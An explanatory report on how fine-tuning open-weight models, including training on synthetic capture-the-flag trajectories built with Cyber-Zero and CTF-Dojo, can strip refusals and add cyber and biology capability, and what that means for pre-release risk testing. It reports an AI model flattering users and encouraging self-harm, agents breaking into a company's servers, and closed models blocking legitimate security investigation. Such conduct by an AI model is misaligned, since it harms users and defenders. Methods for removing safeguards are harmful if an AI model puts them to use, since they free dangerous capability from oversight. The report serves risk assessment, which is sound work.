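# Fine-tuning open-weight models on synthetic task data: how much dangerous capability it adds, and what that means for releasing weights

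## Why a model's refusals say little about its open release

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all from Chinese developers, among the capable open-weight models. Closed-weight models, such as Claude, stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests to them over the internet.

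Developers train most models, open-weight or closed, to refuse harmful requests. When they publish weights, they have tended to estimate the possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, identifies "one key flaw" in such tests: they examine only the released version. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals and also teach it new skills, using training material that other language models now largely write. A reviewer who has to approve or block a release is therefore judging a model that somebody else will later make from the published weights.

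### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment (a token), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The weights are the numbers used in that computation. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), in a 60.8 GiB file that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Producing the file took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which someone who downloads it doesn't have to repeat.

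Training sets a model's weights. A program compares the model's output with a target, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly, then repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks.

In supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies example outputs and the training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. For a prompt $x$ and an example output with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the weights $\theta$ move so as to reduce

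$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

a quantity that is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability after the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning works without example outputs. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a reward $R$, and the weights move so as to raise the average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. Attempts that succeed become more probable. If no attempt at a task ever earns a reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to work with, whereas a worked example can show the model a solution it would not have found. That is one reason for the interest in producing worked examples in bulk.

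### Agents, trajectories and capture-the-flag challenges

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold gives it tools, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, repeatedly until the task ends. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results.

Much of the evidence on dangerous capability comes from agents working on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). In these security exercises, the player must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, website or file. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CTFs as the de facto standard for assessing how well models reason about cybersecurity. They are easy to mark, since a string either matches the flag or does not.

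In a made-up challenge for beginners, an agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, in a folder. The agent reasons that it should see what is there and issues the command that lists the folder. The scaffold runs the command and returns one file name, note.txt. The agent prints the file and gets `synt{jrypbzr}`. It reasons that the curly brackets match the usual form of a flag and that somebody has probably shifted the letters along the alphabet. It tries moving them back by three places and gets `pvkq{govmywo}`, which is still nonsense. It then tries thirteen, gets `flag{welcome}`, and submits that string. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their outputs, including the wrong guess.

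A record like that can also serve as an example output for supervised fine-tuning, so that another model learns to produce similar reasoning and commands when given a similar file.

### Exposing a capability and adding to it

Someone who downloads a model can change it in two ways that matter here. Refusal removal stops the model from declining harmful requests. It only exposes what the model could already do, without teaching it any biology or hacking. Capability training aims to make the model better at some kind of task, and may add abilities that the released version lacked.

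Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections and leave its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

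One of the biology tests on gpt-oss shows that refusals can hide a model's knowledge. The test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then fine-tuned the model both to stop refusing and to do better at biology with a web browser, and it scored higher than the experts. They attribute most of the improvement across their biology tests to removing the refusals and adding the browser.

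The same model never refused a cybersecurity test, perhaps because capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises are ordinary teaching material. The released model's scores therefore already reflected its skill in that set-up, and removing refusals would not have revealed any more. Getting higher scores would require further training.

Zhuo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trajectories that language models had written from participants' published accounts of challenges they had solved. With one attempt per challenge, the model solved 22.0% of 323 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from three collections before fine-tuning and 33.4% after. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for benign purposes, such as general science or legitimate security work, can also add dangerous skill as a by-product.

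It is hard to say how much of such a rise is new capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If that holds here, some of what looks like a new skill was already in the weights, and the training made it usable. The score after training matters for a release decision either way, since an adversary can use the skill whether or not it is new. The distinction does matter for forecasting. Removing refusals can expose only what the model has already learned, and reaching that limit takes little effort. How much capability training can add depends on the data, skill and money of whoever does it, so a reviewer can't look up a single figure.

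### What a test of the released model misses

A refusal test sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. The result describes how the published weights behave if the user doesn't modify them. A capability test on the same weights is more informative, but it understates the model's ability wherever the model refuses, and it leaves out whatever further training could add. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that testing inputs and outputs is useful in outside audits, but that auditors cannot assess the risks of modification that way.

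Filters often screen a closed model's requests and answers, but a reviewer can't rely on them for an open release, because they are separate programs that someone running the weights on their own machine can leave out. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a safeguard that holds once weights are public must survive adversarial fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning by someone trying to defeat it. Researchers are working on such safeguards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still rated technical risk mitigation for open-weight models as immature.

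Refusals are still useful because many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove them, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. For those users, the refusal rate fairly describes how the model will behave. The same report identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Even with the first group, refusals offer less protection than this suggests, because one capable person can alter a model and upload it for everyone else. Thousands of such altered models already circulate.

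*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this problem is not specific to open weights, because many companies with closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to undo safety training too. That is correct, so refusals are weak evidence for those models as well. But a company that sells fine-tuning still holds the weights, so it can inspect the customer's training data, monitor how the customer uses the resulting model and close the account. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can do none of these things.

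Few developers had published tests of modified models by early 2026. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice across developers and jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards.

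### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy of the old one would have kept working. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it can't add mitigations or revoke access after release. Taking down the download page can slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have.

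The developer also can't see how people use an open-weight model on their own hardware, because their requests don't pass through its systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case involving a closed model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. All of this depended on the requests passing through a system that Anthropic oversees.

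A developer who delays release can still publish the weights later, but one who has published them can't take them back. A test before release therefore has to cover what others could do with the weights in the future as well as now. Fine-tuning data, the models that write it, and fine-tuning methods keep improving, so even a careful estimate made this month may be too low in two years.

### What open weights are good for

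Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes the commercial case that open weights let organisations build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, adapt it to their own work, run it where they like, and avoid depending on a single provider. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies as signatories. As an example of the benefits to research, Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science or concentrate large amounts of power.

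Defenders also have a reason to use open-weight models, because closed models can refuse legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, but their safeguards mistook the work for an attempted exploit and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

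People disagree about whether openness generally favours defence. The signatories of the July letter admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", but that broad access might well help attackers more. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while even the best defence would take years to roll out. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, so both sides need evidence about particular models.

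A model's refusal rate is poor evidence for deciding whether to release its weights. The reviewer has to work out how capable other people could make the model, and how much that would add to what they can already do with other models and resources, which remain available whatever the reviewer decides. Hedlin cites a UK government estimate that the leading open models were already only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity in July 2026.

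## Choosing which adversary and which dangers to test for

How capable a model could become through fine-tuning depends on who fine-tunes it, so a ten-point rise in its score means little unless readers know who did the fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that people cannot reliably interpret a test result, or compare it with results from other laboratories, unless the adversary is specified.

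Zhang describes an adversary by six attributes: technical skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute is divided into tiers, with money running from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time from less than a day to more than six months. The attributes can vary independently, so a small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience.

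Fine-tuning on synthetic data also requires training data and often a teacher model (a model whose outputs another model learns to reproduce). Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether needing training data holds adversaries back much. Any such obstacle is smaller when a strong teacher can write the data.

It matters, too, how many failed attempts the adversary can afford. If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

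$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 65% in ten and over 99.9% in a hundred. Testers report the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts as pass@k. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better fits a given adversary's time and money. This agent would look unreliable under pass@5 but almost certain to succeed under pass@100.

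Developers' published safety policies often leave such details out. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve developers. Magic, an AI company, described "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the actor at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

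### OpenAI's expert team

Wallace and colleagues specified the adversary before they tested gpt-oss. They assumed a team with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but unable to train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense for a release decision, because a team that could build an equivalent model would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

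In some ways the adversary they simulated was stronger than this description. They used two things few outsiders have: OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning methods and, in one experiment, an unreleased predecessor of OpenAI's o3 model as a teacher, though its trajectories didn't improve gpt-oss. But their training dataset was fairly small and included no real-world zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers), and their scaffolds were simple. They acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, so their result isn't a strict upper bound even for the adversary they chose.

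The person who trains a model may also not be the person who uses it. In biology, OpenAI's threshold for high risk is whether a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Yet Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A novice could still use such a model if an expert trained it and passed it on. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations, and such a group could do its own training. A reviewer should therefore write down separate assumptions for the trainer and the user.

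Wallace and colleagues tested for these two dangers but not for AI self-improvement, a third that OpenAI tracks. They judged that gpt-oss was not close to a high level of self-improvement capability and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to change this substantially. Their judgement applied to one model in August 2025, so the reviewer of a stronger model has to assess this danger again.

### An adversary with $36

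In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, chose a far poorer adversary. It gets the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, which they price at under $36. OpenAI's assumed budget was at least 27,000 times as large. Their adversary also gets no outside knowledge and no stronger model to learn from, because they wanted to keep clear how much of any improvement came from the model itself.

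InterCode CTF is a set of challenges from a competition for high-school students. Of the challenges used, 54 were set aside for development and 36 for the final test. An unmodified agent running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model solved 58% of the test challenges with one attempt each. The best method within the budget raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

The adversary could change five things:

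- It could let the agent start a challenge again after failing.
- It could allow more rounds of commands within one attempt.
- It could have the model read its failed trajectory and write itself advice for the next attempt, which Wei and colleagues call iterative prompt refinement.
- It could have the model redesign its own workflow, a part of the scaffold, before the attack.
- It could fine-tune the model on its own successful trajectories, which they call self-training.

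Only self-training changes the weights. The best result, a gain of more than 40%, came from prompt refinement, which needs no training, so the gain did not come from fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement from prompt refinement appears to come from trying again. After ten rounds of refinement, an average of 6.7 of the 36 challenges remained unsolved, compared with about 7.0 after ten attempts with an unchanged prompt. Repetition alone gives a relative improvement of about 39% over the 58% solved in a single attempt.

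The evidence for self-training is weaker. The agent solved 33 of the development challenges in one run, and Wei and colleagues trained the model on those 33 trajectories. Including the final evaluation, this used 7.1 of the 8 hours. They report that a model trained for five passes over the data consistently beat the original on the test challenges. But the average number of challenges left unsolved in a single run did not fall. It was 16.2 before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. Ten passes also made the model's attempts less varied, so repeated attempts helped it less. Redesigning the workflow reduced the number of unsolved challenges to about 13 without changing the weights. The paper gives little reason to think that fine-tuning is the best use of such a small budget.

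Wei and colleagues got a large improvement for $36, while OpenAI's simulated team gained little in cybersecurity. These results don't show which adversary is more dangerous, because the experiments differed. Wei and colleagues compared one attempt with many, on challenges for teenagers. OpenAI allowed twelve attempts both before and after training, on professional challenges, and gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

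### Targets that can be reset

Repeated attempts help only if the target allows them. Wei and colleagues distinguish between environments that keep state and those that don't. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords keeps state, because the agent's failures change what it can do next. A program file on the adversary's own computer doesn't keep state, so the agent can analyse it, fail, restore the original file and start again as often as the budget permits.

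Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt when the environment keeps the changes an attempt makes. The adversary then can't repeat the attempt or refine the prompt, but it can still make the attempt longer, improve the workflow or train the model. Longer attempts stopped helping at about 40 rounds of commands. An adversary can still practise if it first gathers information about the target, builds a copy and improves the agent on that copy before attacking the real system once. Training should therefore matter relatively more against live targets, since it can raise the chance of succeeding the first time.

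Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their scores and estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in an isolated test environment. On a live system, needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone who hoped to stay unnoticed. A reviewer who reports only the score after hundreds of attempts would therefore exaggerate the danger to live systems, even though the score is accurate for searches in isolation.

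### When nobody intends harm

Both papers simulate someone who wants a dangerous model, but people could also make one unintentionally. Suppose a security company wants a model that can find weaknesses in its clients' systems. It trains an open-weight model on thousands of solved exercises and publishes the result to help other defenders. Attackers who can download and run the model can then use it without a training budget, data or any knowledge of machine learning.

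The company may also be better able to train it than a criminal group. It can hire specialists openly, pay for a strong teacher model and use clients' data with their permission. A reviewer who asks only what criminals could afford may therefore assume too small a budget. The specialised version may also be less safe in other ways, since Casper and colleagues report that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

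Specialised versions like this one circulate alongside models that people have altered deliberately. Because a developer can't choose who gets openly released weights, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract from them by fine-tuning.

Weaker adversaries are still worth testing, because a well-resourced group might keep its model to itself. According to the framework, fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models also takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A test with a large budget estimates how dangerous the model could become, while tests with small budgets help to show how many people could make it that dangerous.

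### Where success is easy to check

The dangers differ in how easily an adversary can tell whether an attempt worked. In cybersecurity, Wei and colleagues explain, success is usually obvious because the encrypted text becomes readable or the attacker gains access to restricted data. A program can therefore grade thousands of attempts without human help. Solutions to old exercises are also easy to find. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with a web browser, they had to block websites that carried write-ups or source code for the challenges to keep the model from looking up the answers.

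A laboratory procedure can look correct on paper and still fail in the lab, and testing it takes materials, equipment and time. Wallace and colleagues wanted biology tasks that a computer could mark, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into existing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and trained gpt-oss to find them. For one of their tests, biologists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone performed a step wrongly. The biologists submitted more than 100 protocols, and 52 passed quality checks. Another 12 experts answered questions about them to give a human score for comparison.

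Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model can spot a mistake on paper, and someone following its advice might still fail. Zhang cites work by Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Chemistry lab work probably poses the same difficulty, although the tests by Wallace and colleagues mainly concern biology.

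If the value of synthetic data depends on how well it can be checked, it should help most with cyber tasks that resemble capture-the-flag challenges, where published solutions can guide the teacher model and a program can discard failed trajectories. It should help less with long operations against live systems, and least with laboratory work, where a fluent but wrong example could enter the training data unnoticed. This is an inference that none of these studies measured directly.

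OpenAI's results don't fit this inference neatly. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's biology scores more than its cyber scores, though mostly because it removed refusals and added a browser. In the cyber experiment, the teacher's trajectories didn't help even though they had passed an automatic check for success, perhaps because the model had already had so much training that it had little left to learn from them. The inference is a reasonable guide to where a reviewer should look first for gains from synthetic data, but it doesn't justify skipping biology, where a smaller gain could matter more because the possible harm is so large.

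### Matching the test to the adversary

The table lists the four types of actor from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, plus the well-meaning developer. The choice of tests is an inference from the evidence above. Evaluators should also report the score for a single attempt in every test of attacks on live systems.

| Adversary | Assumed resources | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Runs published models and trains nothing | Remove refusals, then measure capability; repeat on popular modified versions after release |
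| Skilled developer | One machine, public tools, a small budget | Spend a fixed small budget on repeated attempts, scaffold changes and brief fine-tuning, and score each separately |
| Well-meaning specialist | Experts, data from the field, a paid teacher model | Fine-tune for legitimate work, then run the tests for dangerous capability |
| Professional team | Engineers who can fine-tune the whole model and build agents | Train on synthetic trajectories and use a purpose-built scaffold |
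| Well-resourced actor | Skill, data and computing power close to the developer's | Fine-tune for maximum danger with the developer's best methods |

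## Making training trajectories from public write-ups and simulated roles

Participants in capture-the-flag competitions often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge. Thousands of these are online, but they leave out many of the steps that a trajectory records. For the beginners' challenge in which an agent had to decode a scrambled flag in note.txt, a participant's write-up might say only that moving each letter thirteen places gives the flag. It would omit the command that listed the folder, the computer's reply, the failed attempt at three places and the reasoning in between. Longer write-ups quote some commands, but people writing after the event have little reason to record everything that didn't work. A model trained to reproduce write-ups would learn to explain solutions, but an agent needs practice in choosing the next command before it knows the solution.

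Rerunning the old challenges would supply the missing parts, but this is often impossible. Zhuo and colleagues explain that most competitions give only temporary access to their vulnerable systems, and that even challenges with public files may lack an environment to run them in. Their group at Amazon's AWS AI Labs published two responses to this problem in August 2025. In Cyber-Zero, language models use a write-up to invent the whole exchange between an agent and a computer. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead rebuilt old challenges as working software and recorded agents solving them.

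### Where the methods come from

Both systems follow a training recipe from software engineering. In 2024 Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, which Zhuo and colleagues describe as the first open training environment for software engineering agents. In the recipe, called rejection sampling, a teacher model attempts each task several times, a program discards the failures, and the successes become examples for supervised fine-tuning. This suits software repair because public projects contain large amounts of code and records of how people fixed reported problems. Cybersecurity has no comparable supply of ready-to-run tasks.

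Cyber-Zero also relies on personas, which are descriptions of characters for a language model to play. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, used them to make synthetic data more varied. A model that writes thousands of maths problems may start repeating itself, but the problems are more likely to differ if it has to write one that a nurse might set and another that a ship's pilot might set. Ge and colleagues, at Tencent, gathered one billion personas from web data. They inferred some from web texts and others from their relationships to existing personas, as a nurse could lead to a patient, according to The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation*. *Polypersona* (2025) lists mathematics, logical reasoning, instructions, tools and game characters among the kinds of data that such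 personas help to produce.

Zhuo and colleagues cite this work, but Cyber-Zero uses personas differently. It has only two, a contestant and a computer terminal. Each persona defines a model's task and comes with different information. The variety in the data comes mainly from the write-ups.

Developers of general-purpose models use personas too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on an agentic model that runs on a user's own device, describes two ways to create them. One samples an age, a region and five personality scores, with ages concentrated between 25 and 35 and nobody under 18. The other gives the model a passage of real text, asks who might have written or engaged with it, and has the model describe that person's routine, relationships and goals. The report cites evidence that personas based on long real texts match the spread of personality traits among people better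 than personas a model samples by itself.

Anyone can download personas in bulk. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) compares the collections that were public as of August 2026, one of which has 21 million entries, and lists loss of diversity and amplified bias as known failures of synthetic data. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes current personas as often shallow and simplistic. A detailed persona doesn't guarantee that the model will stay in character, either. *MatrAIx* (2026) places simulated people in surveys, chats, websites and apps, and uses programs to check the outcome of each task. In a controlled study of 400 trials, the simulated people showed or correctly suppressed the assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time.

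Simulating a computer leaves less room for error than simulating a shopper, because a command usually has one correct reply, while a simulated shopper who behaves oddly may still resemble some real shopper.

### How Cyber-Zero simulates a challenge

Zhuo and colleagues collected write-ups from CTFtime, a website that gathers them. Many contained little except a link to another site or to a repository no longer in use, so the researchers dropped the very short ones. Others left out the task description or the list of files. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, to fill in such details and extract the flags, and kept only write-ups with a verifiable flag. They also excluded the competitions that their tests draw on. That left 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges, from 543 competitions between 2017 and 2025.

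DeepSeek-V3 then plays both roles. As the contestant, it gets what a competitor would get, such as the task description and the available files, but not the write-up or the flag. It reasons in words and issues one command at a time. No commands are run, so as the terminal, it has to produce the reply that a real computer would have given, including any error message. It gets the write-up and the flag for this role, and has to keep its replies consistent as the contestant creates and edits files.

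In the note.txt challenge, the simulation might turn a one-sentence write-up into a record of commands, replies and mistakes. The contestant asks for a list of files, and the terminal makes up a plausible listing with a size and a date. When the contestant opens the file, the terminal supplies `synt{jrypbzr}`. The contestant reverses the text, then tries shifting the letters three places, and gets nonsense both times. After a few more failures, the terminal adds a marked hint that other distances are possible. The contestant tries thirteen and submits `flag{welcome}`.

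Zhuo and colleagues found the hints crucial, because without them the contestant struggled to find flags and produced far fewer successful trajectories. The terminal is supposed to give a hint only when the contestant keeps making mistakes or pursues an unproductive approach. The hint should be brief, such as a suggestion to look at a file again, and shouldn't reveal the whole solution.

Zhuo and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which one model writes the whole trajectory in a single pass. The trajectories were too linear. They were shorter and contained few errors, because a model that writes both sides of an exchange is unlikely to get stuck. Two Qwen3 models trained on them did worse than before training. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the high-school challenges fell from 60.4% to 34.1%, and the share of attempts in which it issued the same command three times in a row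 rose from 11.1% to 54.9%. When it was trained on trajectories from the two-role method instead, that share fell to 7.8%.

One explanation is that the single-pass data seldom showed a command failing, so the model had few examples of what to do after a failure. The comparison can't confirm this because the single-pass trajectories were also shorter.

Some of the failures in the two-role trajectories are staged, because Zhuo and colleagues instruct the contestant to make mistakes on purpose and discourage short solutions. An agent that is really stuck may make different mistakes, but the improvement over single-pass data suggests that partly staged failures are still useful.

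Each finished trajectory has to pass several checks:

- The contestant must have recovered exactly the right flag.
- Its messages must fit the format of the scaffold that will later run the trained model, with one command in each.
- The terminal's replies must follow the required format and look realistic.
- A language model must judge that the trajectory agrees with the original write-up.

None of these checks involves running a command. At three trajectories per write-up, Zhuo and colleagues would have generated 18,564. They trained on 9,464, about half, after removing those that failed the checks or were too long for their computing power. The length limit probably removed more trajectories for difficult challenges, which tend to take longer to solve.

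### How CTF-Dojo runs real challenges

CTF-Dojo uses an archive kept by pwn.college, a security-teaching project at Arizona State University, which includes brief notes on how to reproduce each challenge. Zhuo and colleagues took 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Each challenge needs a container, an isolated package with the software and settings it needs to work. When one of the researchers built containers by hand, it took up to an hour per challenge. The team had DeepSeek-V3 write the configuration files instead, which took half a second on average.

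An automatic check then tested whether each container started and whether its services responded over the network. Zhuo and colleagues ran the whole process three times, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed every time. They also tested a tenth of the challenges by hand. A challenge can still contain errors even if its software works. They found four bugs in the archive itself, and a wrongly recorded flag could make a correct solution count as a failure.

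Agents attempt these challenges in the ordinary way and see the real error message if their program contains a mistake. But they get no advice from the terminal, and the teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, often failed.

To get more successes, Zhuo and colleagues used write-ups as temporary hints. They collected 8,361 write-ups and matched 252 to 150 of the challenges. They removed any flags from the write-ups, added one to the agent's instructions, and told the agent to use its ideas without referring to the text. Afterwards they deleted the write-up from the trajectory, so the agent appears to have worked without help.

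In a comparison across six models, the hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. The weakest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, had the largest relative gain, from 12.9% to 21.1% of the challenges. DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 30.4% to 33.9%. Hints may therefore matter most to someone who only has a weak teacher model.

Zhuo and colleagues also varied incidental features of each challenge between attempts, such as file locations, and inserted code that has no effect. Over four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these variations and 169 without them. The researchers suggest that the variety stops agents from relying on accidental details. It also helps when a container has a faulty configuration, because an identical copy will fail every time, while a different one may happen to work.

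Between them, the two teachers solved 274 challenges at least once. Both solved 181, DeepSeek-V3 alone solved another 49, and Qwen3-Coder alone solved 44, so using a second teacher widened the range of the data even though the two were similarly strong. They produced 1,006 successful trajectories, most of which took between 5 and 15 turns. Zhuo and colleagues kept 486 after removing duplicates and limiting each challenge to two trajectories.

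### Cost and scale

The teachers made twelve attempts at each CTF-Dojo challenge, about 7,900 in total, and roughly one in eight succeeded. In Cyber-Zero, about half of the trajectories reached the training set. DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant there and was also one of the CTF-Dojo teachers, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Differences between the challenges may explain part of it, but Cyber-Zero's simulated terminal also had the answer and could steer the contestant towards it.

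Simulating a new challenge requires only a usable write-up, but the teacher has to write both sides of every exchange, including long printouts that a real computer would produce with almost no computation. In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues criticise their own earlier approach because it takes substantial computing power and its trajectories are hard to verify. With working challenges, the effort goes into building containers and into failed attempts. Working challenges also limit the size of the dataset, because somebody must have preserved the files. CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many trajectories as Cyber-Zero, but models trained on the two datasets had similar scores.

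| | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No set-up per challenge, but the teacher writes both sides of the exchange | A model builds the containers; about seven attempts fail for each that succeeds |
| Scale | 4,610 challenges, 9,464 trajectories used | 658 challenges, of which the teachers solved 274; 486 trajectories used |
| Truthfulness of the replies | A model guesses them | Working software produces them, though some containers may be faulty |
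| Leakage of the answer | The terminal has the write-up and the flag, and may give hints | For up to 150 challenges, the agent sees a write-up without its flag |

Neither method needs a closed model. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict the use of their models' outputs for training. Anyone with enough computing power can run DeepSeek-V3 privately, so a reviewer can't assume that a provider would notice someone making such data and intervene.

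### Faults to look for in the training data

Checks on the flag and the format miss serious errors in synthetic trajectories. It is therefore worth reading some of the trajectories, whether a reviewer is commissioning them for a pre-release test or judging a test that someone else ran with them.

A simulated terminal can produce false output. Suppose the contestant in the note.txt challenge mistakenly writes a program that moves the letters twelve places. A real computer would print `ekzf{vdkbnld}`, but a simulated terminal that has the flag may print `flag{welcome}`. The trajectory then passes the check for the right flag, even though it shows a faulty program working.

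Something similar happened in a trajectory that Zhuo and colleagues published as an example of their training data. The challenge, from a 2021 competition, hides its flag with an unusual rule for combining pairs of numbers:

$$(x_1,y_1)\circ(x_2,y_2)=(x_1x_2+Dy_1y_2,\;\; x_1y_2+x_2y_1+2y_1y_2).$$

Here $D$ is a fixed number, and each result is the remainder after division by a large prime. The contestant guesses that the rule is ordinary multiplication of expressions of the form $x+ya$, where $a^2=D$. Multiplying two of these gives

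$$(x_1+y_1a)(x_2+y_2a)=(x_1x_2+Dy_1y_2)+(x_1y_2+x_2y_1)\,a.$$

The term $2y_1y_2$ is missing, so the guess is wrong. It would have been right with $a^2=D+2a$. The contestant sensibly writes a program to compare the two calculations, but the simulated terminal reports that they agree to the last digit. The contestant then bases the rest of its solution on that result.

Later the contestant converts six numbers into text to get the flag. The first number, 6426396020090285276, decodes to text beginning with Y, but the terminal prints the correct flag, which begins with D. In their commentary, Zhuo and colleagues present the trajectory as a successful solution and say that testing confirmed the guess.

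A single example can't show how common such errors are, but a reviewer can estimate the error rate by running a sample of the commands on a real computer. The programs in this example contain all the numbers they need, so checking them doesn't require the original challenge environment. A model might still learn something useful from the example, such as the habit of testing a guess before relying on it.

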